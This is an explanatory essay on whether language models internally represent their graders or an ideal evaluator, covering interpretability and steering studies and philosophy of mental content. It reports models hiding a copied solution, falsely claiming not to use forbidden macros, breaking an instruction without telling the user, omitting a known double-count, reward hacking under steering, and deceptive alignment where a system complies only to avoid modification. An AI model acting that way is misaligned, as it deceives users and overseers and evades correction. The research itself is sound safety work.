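Anthropic distinguishes nominal grader awareness, which is just noting that a grader exists, from exploitative grader awareness, which is considering how the grader will interpret an action. Nominal awareness is compatible with value-tracking, since a student who knows an essay will be marked can still care about the subject. Exploitative awareness is much closer to evaluator-modelling.

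In one transcript, the model was working on a program whose saved history happened to contain the finished solution. Nothing forbade looking at it. In its written reasoning, the model acknowledged the solution and justified copying a name from it by saying the name was reasonably concise. A description of its activations at that point mentioned reasoning that had to look like "good engineering practice" and not just "matching the grader". The model's final report to the user did not mention the solution.

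Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a similar case from an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. The task forbade macros, which are stored shortcuts for longer instructions. The model used one anyway and added a line to its script saying it had not. It never mentioned a grader in its written reasoning, but descriptions of its activations presented the line as a way to mislead a grader.

### Putting activations into words

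These descriptions come from a natural language autoencoder, a pair of language models that translate activations into words and back. One model, the verbalizer, receives the activations at a single token and writes a short description. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to reproduce the original numbers. Both start as copies of the model under study, and the researchers train them together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible:

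accuracy = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and the autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This training does not directly reward a description for being true. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbalizer was right about themes more often than about details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several tokens. However, they could check only claims about the text, since nobody can look up what a model was thinking in the same way. Anthropic also cautions that a description shows only that the model associates its situation with an idea, not that it is acting on the idea.

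One experiment did test whether a description had captured something that influenced the model's behaviour. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a version of the number task that o3 had faced, which asked for a random odd number but hinted at a reward for even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions included it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted the old and new versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often, which is good evidence that the descriptions had captured a belief that influenced its choice. But small changes to the prompt altered the behaviour, and the researchers could not reproduce it on the publicly available version of the model.

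### Where grader awareness appeared

To measure grader awareness in training, Anthropic sampled 50 random tokens from the model's side of each coding transcript and had the autoencoder describe them. Another model picked out the descriptions that mentioned a grader. A Claude model then read those descriptions alongside the nearby text and decided whether the transcript showed unspoken awareness and, if so, which kind.

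If one token in 100 carries a sign of grader awareness, a sample of 50 tokens has only about a 40% chance of including one. And if the first check wrongly flags one description in 1,000, about 5% of transcripts with no grader awareness will contain a false flag, which the second check has to catch.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran into both problems when they used a similar method to check whether Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, and both were about designing evaluations. On a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the method detected suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it.

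Anthropic had already sorted its coding tasks by how easily the model could exploit their graders, some of which are language models. Both kinds of awareness were considerably more common on the high-risk tasks, and exploitative awareness occurred almost exclusively there. Nearly all of it was unspoken. Both kinds also grew during training on the high-risk tasks, and nominal awareness grew more. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning also found an increase but flagged far fewer transcripts. In transcripts of ordinary use inside Anthropic, the autoencoder found little grader awareness.

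Anthropic checked the autoencoder with probes, which test whether activations point in a direction associated with some idea. For the direction, the researchers used the difference between the activations at the end of the phrase "The Assistant is writing code:" and those at the end of a version that added a training episode and a grade. Activations from the high-risk tasks lay closer to this direction than those from the low-risk tasks. Within the high-risk group, activations from transcripts that the autoencoder method had classed as aware lay closer than the rest. The second comparison is more convincing because the high-risk and low-risk tasks probably differ in more than their graders.

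Anthropic also tried sparse autoencoders, the tool that helped one team find the objective planted in Haiku, but could not measure grader awareness with them. The right features may not have existed, or the procedure for interpreting features may have missed them.

### What happens without the grader representation

These findings don't show whether grader awareness affects what the model does, so Anthropic tested this with steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations, or removing one, while it runs. On a sample of high-risk tasks, the researchers steered the model away from three directions related to graders, weakly enough that its writing hardly got worse. The steered model was less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, draw attention to its own good conduct, or announce that it had followed the user's instructions.

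The steered model also earned less reward for its behaviour. The drop was largest with the direction most specifically about exploiting a judge, which would be surprising if steering had simply disturbed the model. But the effects were mostly superficial. If a user asked for a bug fix that left the tests alone, the steered and unsteered models would probably write much the same fix. The unsteered model would be more likely to add that it had left the tests alone, as instructed, which might please a grader but adds little to the fix.

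Anthropic saw no egregious increase in misaligned behaviour when it used steering to weaken the model's grader representation. If the model had been behaving well only because it expected to be graded, this should have made it behave worse. The steering was gentle, though, so the result is only modest evidence that something else supports the good behaviour. Anthropic did not report steering the model towards grader awareness to see whether it cheated more.

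Another experiment shows more directly that the grader representation is not the only influence. The researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like ordinary use, with more realistic requests and parts of the software that Claude normally runs in. The same habits became less common and the reward fell, but grader awareness fell only modestly, so something else in the original prompts must have been encouraging those habits too. This model therefore represents its grader, and the representation is one influence on some of its behaviour on some training tasks.

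### Thinking about a grader who is not there

Anthropic's July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 includes cases in which the model had not been told about a grader. In one, the model was auditing expenses and noticed that two overlapping rules would make it count the same receipt twice. It wrote in its reasoning that it would include both charges and mention the overlap. Descriptions of its activations at the same tokens included "maybe the grader is lenient" and "the grader likely won't care". Its final report gave the double-counted total and did not mention the overlap.

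In another case, during internal use at Anthropic, the model had clear instructions not to fetch web pages with a certain command. It used the command anyway and did not tell the user. The autoencoder's output suggested that the model was speculating about how a grader might see this, although it was not in training. If that is right, the model was estimating whether a nonexistent grader would approve while a user was relying on it to follow the rule.

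Graded tasks came first in Anthropic's list of themes from these investigations. However, the investigators mostly examined transcripts that other monitoring had flagged as concerning, and most of the transcripts came from an early version of Opus 5, so the list doesn't show how often the model thinks about graders in ordinary use.

Anthropic found some evidence on the other side when it checked a sample of 350 transcripts from tests of hacking and AI research skills for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose. In sixteen, the model found a way to score more points but decided against it because it would be "gaming" the test or would miss the point of the task. A model that cared only about its score would have taken the points. Claude Fable 5 could still have been trying to please a different evaluator who was looking for restraint. The check was also not designed to count how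 often the model did take such points.

### Steering towards a script or a person

If a model represents its grader, the kind of grader it represents may also matter. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, published in September 2026, reports an experiment on Qwen3.6-27B, an openly available model. The researchers wrote 270 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in each pair set the same task, but one said that a script would check the answer and the other said that a human would evaluate it. The researchers averaged the differences in activations across the pairs, then either added the result to the model's activations at every token or subtracted it.

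Steering towards the script made the model more likely to kill a man in one test scenario and to leak company secrets in another. It also sought more power and caused more physical harm in text adventure games, and gave more false answers to a quiz about common misconceptions. It gave some of those answers despite recognising that they were false, reasoning that the quiz looked like trivia and that the popular misconception is often the "right" answer in trivia. This is a clear case of a system following an evaluator it believes to be mistaken.

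Some results do not fit the title. Steering towards the script made the model deceive and manipulate less in the games and slightly improved its behaviour in a blackmail scenario. Steering towards the human made it more sycophantic and made it cheat more on a set of impossible coding tasks. Neither direction clearly affected how often it refused harmful requests.

The prompts differed in more than who was grading, since a script usually checks whether an answer is correct, while a person may judge its overall quality. One commenter repeated part of the experiment with one direction for human versus automated graders, another for overall quality versus correctness, and a random direction as a control. In each pair in the table, the first number is for steering towards a human grader or overall quality, and the second is for steering towards an automated grader or correctness. The order means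 nothing for the random direction.

| Direction | Rate of killing, weak steering | Reward-hacking measure, strong steering |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 54% / 88% | 5 / 32 |
| Who grades | 72% / 72% | 8 / 30 |
| What counts as a good answer | 56% / 78% | 11 / 16 |
| Random | 66% / 72% | 17 / 14 |

Who the grader is accounts for most of the change in reward hacking but none of the change in killing, which depends on what the grader is looking for. Under strong steering, even the random direction changed how often the model leaked secrets, from 94% when steered one way to 48% when steered the other, so disturbing the model in almost any way can have a large effect in the secret-leaking scenarios.

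It is hard to see why a script that checks answers would reward killing anybody. The researchers suspect that the direction brings out a different persona, perhaps one that treats the task as a game to exploit ruthlessly. One of them said in the discussion that Qwen rarely seems to reason about its grader, and guessed that training had reinforced bad habits that appear in certain contexts. If so, much of this behaviour is not evaluator-modelling, since the model isn't working out what anyone would approve of. A commenter replied that more capable models do reason about graders, and cited experiments like those on o3, where changing a model's beliefs about its grader changed how the model behaved.

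The researchers call their results early. They tested one fairly small model, no realistic training set-up matches their human grader, and steering can produce behaviour that no ordinary prompt would. Their first experiments, which used only prompts, suggested the same conclusion.

### A direction for being on the right track

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a direction in a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, that has less to do with graders. In reinforcement learning, the value of a situation is the reward an agent can expect from then on, which may have nothing to do with moral value. The researchers generated 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden criterion, such as including a dash, and a user replies +1 or −1. A player that has worked out the criterion is sure to succeed once it writes the dash, so the researchers computed the direction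 by subtracting the average activations before that point from the average activations after it.

The words after the dash always come later in the paragraph than the words before it, so the axis could partly represent position. Other tests avoid this problem. On competition mathematics, Qwen's activations lay further along the axis when it was confident of its answer, and dropped just before it wrote something like "Wait" and changed course. Qwen changed course less often when steered up the axis and more often when steered down it.

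The axis does not seem to represent goodness, partly because a dash doesn't make a paragraph good. The researchers also trained 50 copies of the model to prefer an arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit", to a few alternatives. The preferred word scored highest on the axis in 21% of trials before this training, which is about chance, and in 36.2% after it. When the researchers told some of these copies to use their preferred word in variable names, the copies wrote code with fewer comments, as the original model did when steered up the axis. Using the word apparently made them more confident in their code, although it doesn't make code better.

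The model also does not seem to use this direction to choose between options. When the researchers raised the value of one option in a user's list, the model did not pick it more often. They conclude that the direction reflects the model's confidence in its own course rather than how desirable an option is. It is therefore a poor candidate for estimated approval (Â), which an evaluator-modeller uses to choose.

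Success at whatever the user asked for is a better fit. Among real requests to chatbots, some of the highest values were for requests to extract a figure from a text, and some of the lowest were for questions such as whether Taiwan is part of China. That question is hard to answer to everyone's satisfaction, though there is nothing bad about asking it.

That last example could also be about approval. The game does not separate approval from success either, because the user's +1 stands for both. In another experiment, a model trained to recognise certain prompts as evaluations had higher values on those prompts than on ordinary ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model might connect evaluation with reward, or that evaluations might have clearer criteria for success.

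A misprinted answer key could help decide between these explanations. Suppose the correct answer to a user's problem is 17, but the model knows that the marker's key lists 71. The axis should be higher when the model writes 17 if it tracks success at the task, and higher when the model writes 71 if it tracks the marker's approval. To test whether it tracks goodness, researchers could ask for a convincing phishing email, since a better email would satisfy the user and do more harm. Jiang and colleagues similarly propose training models to misbehave and checking whether they then assign higher value to misbehaving.

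## Whether a model's internals could separate an ideal evaluator from the good

A frog flicks out its tongue at any small, dark, moving thing it sees. Around a pond, most such things are flies. Philosophers disagree about whether the brain state that triggers the tongue represents flies or just small, dark, moving things. The answer determines what counts as a mistake. A frog that snaps at a pellet rolled past it has made a mistake if the state represents flies, but not if it represents small, dark, moving things, because the pellet is one.

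Suppose researchers find that a chatbot's activations along one direction are high when it warns the man on warfarin about ibuprofen and low when it encourages him to take it. The direction might represent what is good for him or what an evaluator would approve of. If the evaluator is a marker with a misprinted answer key, researchers can check whether the direction follows the key or the correct answer where the key is wrong. An ideal evaluator makes no such errors, so they would have to look for a difference in how the network reaches its answer.

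### What the frog's brain represents

Many philosophers explain what a mental state represents by its biological function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* surveys these theories and Jerry Fodor's objection to them. If flies and small, dark, moving things always occur together where frogs live, snapping at one is as useful as snapping at the other. The function of the frog's detector could then be described as finding flies or as finding small, dark, moving things, and the frog's evolution gives no reason to prefer either description. Training on ratings leaves a similar ambiguity, since the predictor and the value-tracker earn the same reward for the same answer.

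The usual reply is that two effects can always occur together even though only one explains why an organ exists. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive. This reply works for hearts but doesn't settle the frog's case. Frogs got food by detecting small, dark, moving things, so the detecting and the eating both helped them survive.

Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, but certain ocean bacteria pose a difficulty for this view. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into mud with little oxygen, where they are safe. Someone with a bar magnet can lead them up into oxygen-rich water, where they die. The magnets have misled the bacteria if their function is to indicate a lack of oxygen, but not if it is to indicate magnetic north. Dretske therefore required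 that a creature be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing, so that no fixed list of cues could replace that thing as what the state represents. Barry Loewer objected that a creature stops learning when it dies, so the list of cues is complete by then.

Dretske's requirement would not separate goodness from ideal approval if the two always agree, because every new sign a chatbot learned of one would also be a sign of the other. It would help more with a question such as whether a chatbot represents danger to a patient. If the chatbot recognised the danger from a drug's name, a blood test or a photograph of a label, and kept learning new signs, it would more plausibly be representing the danger itself than any particular phrase.

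Ruth Millikan starts with the frog's prey-catching system, which uses the signal. That system fed frogs only when there was food where they snapped, so Millikan concludes that the signal means "frog food". Karen Neander starts instead with the visual system, which produces the signal. It responds to size, darkness and movement but cannot detect nutrients, so evolution cannot have favoured it for detecting them. Neander concludes that the signal means something like "small, dark, moving thing".

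The encyclopedia does not apply these theories to chatbots. If we do, then on a view like Millikan's, the direction in the chatbot's activations may represent whatever had to be present for training to reinforce its use, which was a high rating. On a view like Neander's, the direction represents what the network can detect in the conversation, such as signs of bleeding. Two researchers could therefore agree about every number in the network and still disagree about whether the direction represents approval. Bergman suggests accepting that some representations have no determinate content, much as "bald" has no sharp boundary. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, observes that people are reluctant to accept such indeterminacy, even when they disagree about what the content is.

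### Three sides and three angles

A pellet lets us see how the frog treats something that is not a fly, but no such test is possible for properties that cannot occur separately. For example, a closed figure with straight sides that is triangular (has three angles) must also be trilateral (have three sides), and vice versa. Fodor argued that no history of selection could explain how a mind represents one of these properties and not the other.

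One answer in the encyclopedia is that if the two properties have all the same effects, they may be a single property that people represent in two ways, one using the idea of an angle and the other using the idea of a side. This answer fits the constitution reading, on which ideal approval makes things good. Goodness and ideal approval would then be a single property, but a network could still represent it with or without a model of an evaluator.

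In 1982 the philosopher Elliott Sober described a machine that makes such a difference easier to see. It sorts pieces of wire with two detectors. The first lets a wire through only if it forms a closed figure with straight sides, and the second only if it has three angles. Sober thought that being a triangle causes a wire to come out of the machine, while being trilateral does not, and concluded that these are different properties.

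Marshall (2022), in *The Dual Detector Argument against the Modal Theory*, disputes this. No single part of the machine responds to the whole property of being a triangle, since one detector checks that the wire is closed and straight-sided and the other counts its angles. Sober could reply that being a triangle is still a cause, because a wire that was not a triangle would not have come out, but the same reasoning would make being trilateral a cause too.

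Marshall's objection seems right about the number of properties, but it does not address the machine's method, which is what matters for AI. Neither philosopher considers a second machine that counts sides instead of angles. It would sort every wire the same way as the first. But if the detector for closed figures were disconnected from both machines, an open zigzag with four straight segments would pass the angle-counter and fail the side-counter, because it has three angles and four sides. All triangular figures would still be trilateral, and vice versa, but an open figure can have three angles without having three sides. Likewise, even if researchers cannot separate ideal approval from goodness, they might be able to separate the parts that a network uses to work them out.

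### Jesus, Luther and Pascal

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) distinguishes three ways a system could come to do exactly what its training rewards. Training can build the rewarded objective into the system, which then pursues it directly. The system can instead learn what its training rewards, as a fact about the world, and have a goal that "points to" that knowledge. Or it can have the same knowledge but a different goal, and comply only because compliance serves that goal.

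In a later talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger illustrates this with an analogy from Buck Shlegeris. The Christian God wants people to follow the Bible, and three men follow it perfectly for different reasons, so God cannot tell them apart by their behaviour. Jesus wants exactly what God wants. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible says, so he studies it closely. Blaise Pascal would rather do mathematics, but he obeys because he fears hell.

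A toy example from Hubinger and colleagues shows why a system might behave like Pascal. A robot on a small grid has the goal of reaching corner B, but its training rewards reaching corner A. It will run five times, and its developers can modify it only after each of the first two runs. If it goes to B on the first run, they change its goal to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, they leave its goal alone, and it can go to B on the remaining three. To choose the second course for this reason, the robot has to know all this and care about later runs, and Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear when training would make it care about them.

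They also compare what each system requires. A Jesus-like system has to store the whole objective, while the others can look parts of it up, which may make them simpler to specify. But looking things up takes time, and a Pascal-like system must also watch for chances to stop complying. A system can also look in the wrong place. In the talk, Hubinger gives the example of a duckling that treats the first thing it sees as its mother, which fails if it sees a person first.

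A "Jesus-like" system here is one that shares the objective that training rewards, whether or not that objective is good. A system that directly wanted what a biased reward model rewards would be Jesus-like, even though it would put chocolate in omelettes. A value-tracker is a Jesus-like system whose built-in objective happens to be good. Alicia, who follows the saints because she thinks rightness consists in their approval, is more like Luther, while Brandi, who wants them to like her, is more like Pascal.

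Hubinger uses the three men to discuss which kind of system is likely to result from training. The same examples can also illustrate what would happen if researchers disabled part of a system.

| | Loses the Bible | Stops believing in hell |
|---|---|---|
| Jesus | Behaves as before | Behaves as before |
| Luther | No longer knows what to do | Behaves as before |
| Pascal | No longer knows what to do | Returns to mathematics |

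In a Jesus-like chatbot, signs that the man might bleed would feed directly into the choice of answer. The chatbot might also have a model of its evaluator, but it would still give the warning if researchers disabled that model. In a Luther-like chatbot, the signs of bleeding would feed into a predicted verdict, and the verdict into the answer. A Pascal-like chatbot would also predict the verdict, and then its consequences, such as retraining. Disabling the prediction of the verdict would leave either of these two chatbots with only habit to guide its answer. To tell them apart, researchers would have to disable the expectation of consequences, after which only the Pascal-like chatbot would turn to its own goal.

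Real networks are unlikely to divide so neatly. Just as Luther might know much of the Bible by heart, a network that has predicted the same verdict thousands of times may answer from habit, as Haiku apparently did when it recommended chocolate. A network's knowledge of evaluators also overlaps with its knowledge of people in general. Disabling its knowledge of evaluators could make even a Jesus-like chatbot worse at noticing that a user is frightened, and researchers could mistake this for a loss of concern.

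Pascal's position also makes little sense if the evaluator is ideal and imaginary, because an imaginary evaluator cannot retrain a model. A Pascal-like system would follow an ideal evaluator's verdicts only if it expected real developers to enforce them, and then it would do better to model the developers, including their mistakes. This leaves the Jesus-like and Luther-like systems to compare.

### Predicting an evaluator nobody has met

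Nobody has a record of an ideal evaluator's verdicts to consult, as Luther had the Bible. To predict a verdict, a chatbot has to decide how much the bleeding, the back pain and the other painkillers should each count, and by then it already has an answer. Adding "and so an ideal evaluator would approve" seems to contribute nothing. Zangwill raised the same suspicion about Kawall's virtuous observers. If the evaluator does add nothing, a Luther-like system that models it is a Jesus-like system with one unnecessary step.

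Some evidence about people supports this. Many believers think of God as a perfectly informed and perfectly good judge. *Believers' estimates of God's beliefs are more egocentric* (Epley, Converse and colleagues, 2009) reports surveys in which people's own views on social and ethical issues matched their estimates of God's views more closely than their estimates of other people's views. The other people included Bill Gates and George W. Bush, according to the University of Chicago's summary (2009).

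The surveys alone could mean that believers adopt the views they think God holds. The researchers therefore tried to change people's own views, for example by having them give a speech for or against the death penalty. The speakers' estimates of God's view shifted along with their own views, while their estimates of other people's views shifted less consistently. In a brain-scanning study, people's brain activity was much the same when they thought about God's beliefs as when they thought about their own, but it differed when they thought about another person's. Similar activity in a brain region doesn't prove that it is doing the same calculation, so the speech experiment is better evidence than the scans.

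The researchers allow that God's presumed views may still guide people who are unsure of their own, and they studied believers rather than chatbots. Still, the study describes what an idle evaluator would look like. When someone's own opinion changes, the opinion they attribute to the perfect judge changes with it.

But even if the evaluator is idle, the system does not necessarily track what is good. The believers consulted their own opinions, which could be wrong. A chatbot may have learned how to weigh considerations from hurried raters who liked confident prose. If it uses those weights to predict an ideal evaluator, it is following the raters. The idle-evaluator argument shows at most that the system acts on its own view of what is good, wherever that view came from.

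A detailed description of the evaluator can also affect what the system recommends. The farmer's system recommended cages because its developers had described an evaluator who imagined the experience of every *person*. Changing that word to "animal" would have changed the recommendation, with no new information about hens. The argument is more convincing if the developers just write "wise", because the system then has to supply its own idea of wisdom.

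Whether an evaluator is idle depends partly on the particular network. The evaluator is idle if researchers could disable the step that represents its verdict and the network would still give the same advice for the same reasons. If disabling that step would make the advice incoherent, the evaluator is not idle, even if the network reaches the verdict by weighing the same considerations as a value-tracker.

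### A belief that contradicts itself

Researchers could also change the network's beliefs instead of its parts, as OpenAI and Apollo Research did with the o3 checkpoints. They designed that test for graders with definite preferences, and its results are harder to interpret when the grader is an ideal evaluator. Suppose a copy of a chatbot is trained on thousands of documents in which an ideal evaluator approves of taking ibuprofen with warfarin. A Luther-like copy would start to recommend the combination, but a value-tracker might too, because the approval of someone fully informed, impartial and wise is excellent evidence that the combination is safe.

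With real graders, the researchers blocked this kind of inference by adding that users preferred the opposite. Here they would have to add to the documents that the combination is bad even though an ideal evaluator approves of it. On the constitution reading, this would make the combination both good and bad. On the detection reading, it makes sense but conflicts with the assumption that an ideal evaluator is never wrong. A sensible chatbot would probably conclude that the evaluator in the documents was not ideal. The chatbot's behaviour would then show how it treats a fallible evaluator, which the original test measured.

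One reply is that a system can hold incoherent beliefs, as people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) gives examples of people treating two claims differently even though the claims must both be true or both be false. They expect a better outcome when told they have a 40% chance of success than when told they have a 60% chance of failure. They can know that all woodchucks are woodchucks without knowing that all woodchucks are whistle-pigs, although these are the same animal. They can also hold contradictory beliefs, which is often what it means to be confused.

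People can even reason sensibly from impossible suppositions. Thomas Hobbes thought he had squared the circle, which is mathematically impossible. It sounds true that if he had secretly done it, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared, and it sounds false that they would have. The standard logic makes both claims trivially true, and some philosophers defend that result. But a chatbot doesn't have to resolve the dispute to work out that the man would still bleed if, impossibly, an ideal evaluator approved of the ibuprofen.

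This reply shows that the experiment is possible, but its results could be hard to interpret. Someone asked to draw a triangle with four sides might draw a triangle or a square, and we would learn more about how they understood the request than about what they know of geometry. Likewise, a chatbot that kept warning the man might care about him, or might have forgotten what the documents said about the evaluator. The o3 researchers already had to worry that their models recalled only one party's preference. A model given contradictory documents could resolve the contradiction by ignoring one half, and which half might depend on how vividly the documents described each.

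Changing a theory, as in the test that separated Alicia from Brandi, may work better than planting a contradiction. A chatbot could come to believe that philosophers had refuted the link between ideal approval and goodness. That belief may be necessarily false, but it isn't an obvious contradiction, so the chatbot has less reason to reject half of it. Changing a theory does not help with a system whose only idea of "good" is "what an ideal evaluator would approve". For that system, damage may be the more promising test.

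### Damage and retraining

Two networks that always make the same choices could still fail differently, just as the angle-counting and side-counting machines gave the same answer for every wire until someone disconnected a detector. If a printer left the word "not" out of a commandment, Luther might obey the misprint, while Jesus would act as before. A chatbot that relies on a model of an ideal evaluator likewise has a part that later training could distort. If its developers retrained it on ratings from customers who liked reassurance, the evaluator it models might become more reassuring. Its advice could then change on many subjects, including drugs that never came up in the retraining.

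Retraining could weaken a value-tracker's concern for users or give it false beliefs about drugs, even though it has no picture of an evaluator to distort. A value-tracker may also be harder to correct. According to Hubinger and colleagues, a system with a built-in objective has no reason to change that objective when it learns more about what its training was meant to reward, whereas a Luther-like system could revise its picture of the evaluator.

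A defender of the argument that modelling an ideal evaluator amounts to valuing the good can accept all this. The argument assumes a system that always chooses the option with the highest ideal approval, and a damaged system no longer does. Two systems may also have the same values even if the same damage would affect them differently. A blow to the head might end one mother's love for her child and leave another's intact, but that wouldn't show that the first mother had loved her child less before the blow.

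That seems right about random damage, but less so about systematic changes. Suppose that whenever researchers altered a chatbot's picture of the evaluator, its advice followed the new picture, even when it still believed that the man would bleed. This would look less like the effect of a head injury and more like a sign of what the chatbot had been following. On the thicker version of functionalism, where what a state responds to inside the system is part of valuing, this dependence on the evaluator would count as a difference in values. On the thin version, where valuing is only choosing, it would count only if the altered chatbot's choices showed something about the original's.

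The experiments on Haiku, o3 and Claude Fable 5 cannot show whether a model's internals could separate an ideal evaluator from the good, because they concerned graders with particular preferences or faults. Harris and colleagues came closer by describing an evaluator who was not suggestible, but they measured what their model wrote and did not disable anything inside it. Researchers could train one copy of a small model to write down an ideal evaluator's verdict before giving advice, and another to give the same advice straight from the facts. They could then suppress each copy's representation of evaluators. If both copies went on giving the same advice, the first was probably not using the verdict it wrote down. If only the first copy's advice got worse, it had been relying on the evaluator, which the advice alone could not have shown.
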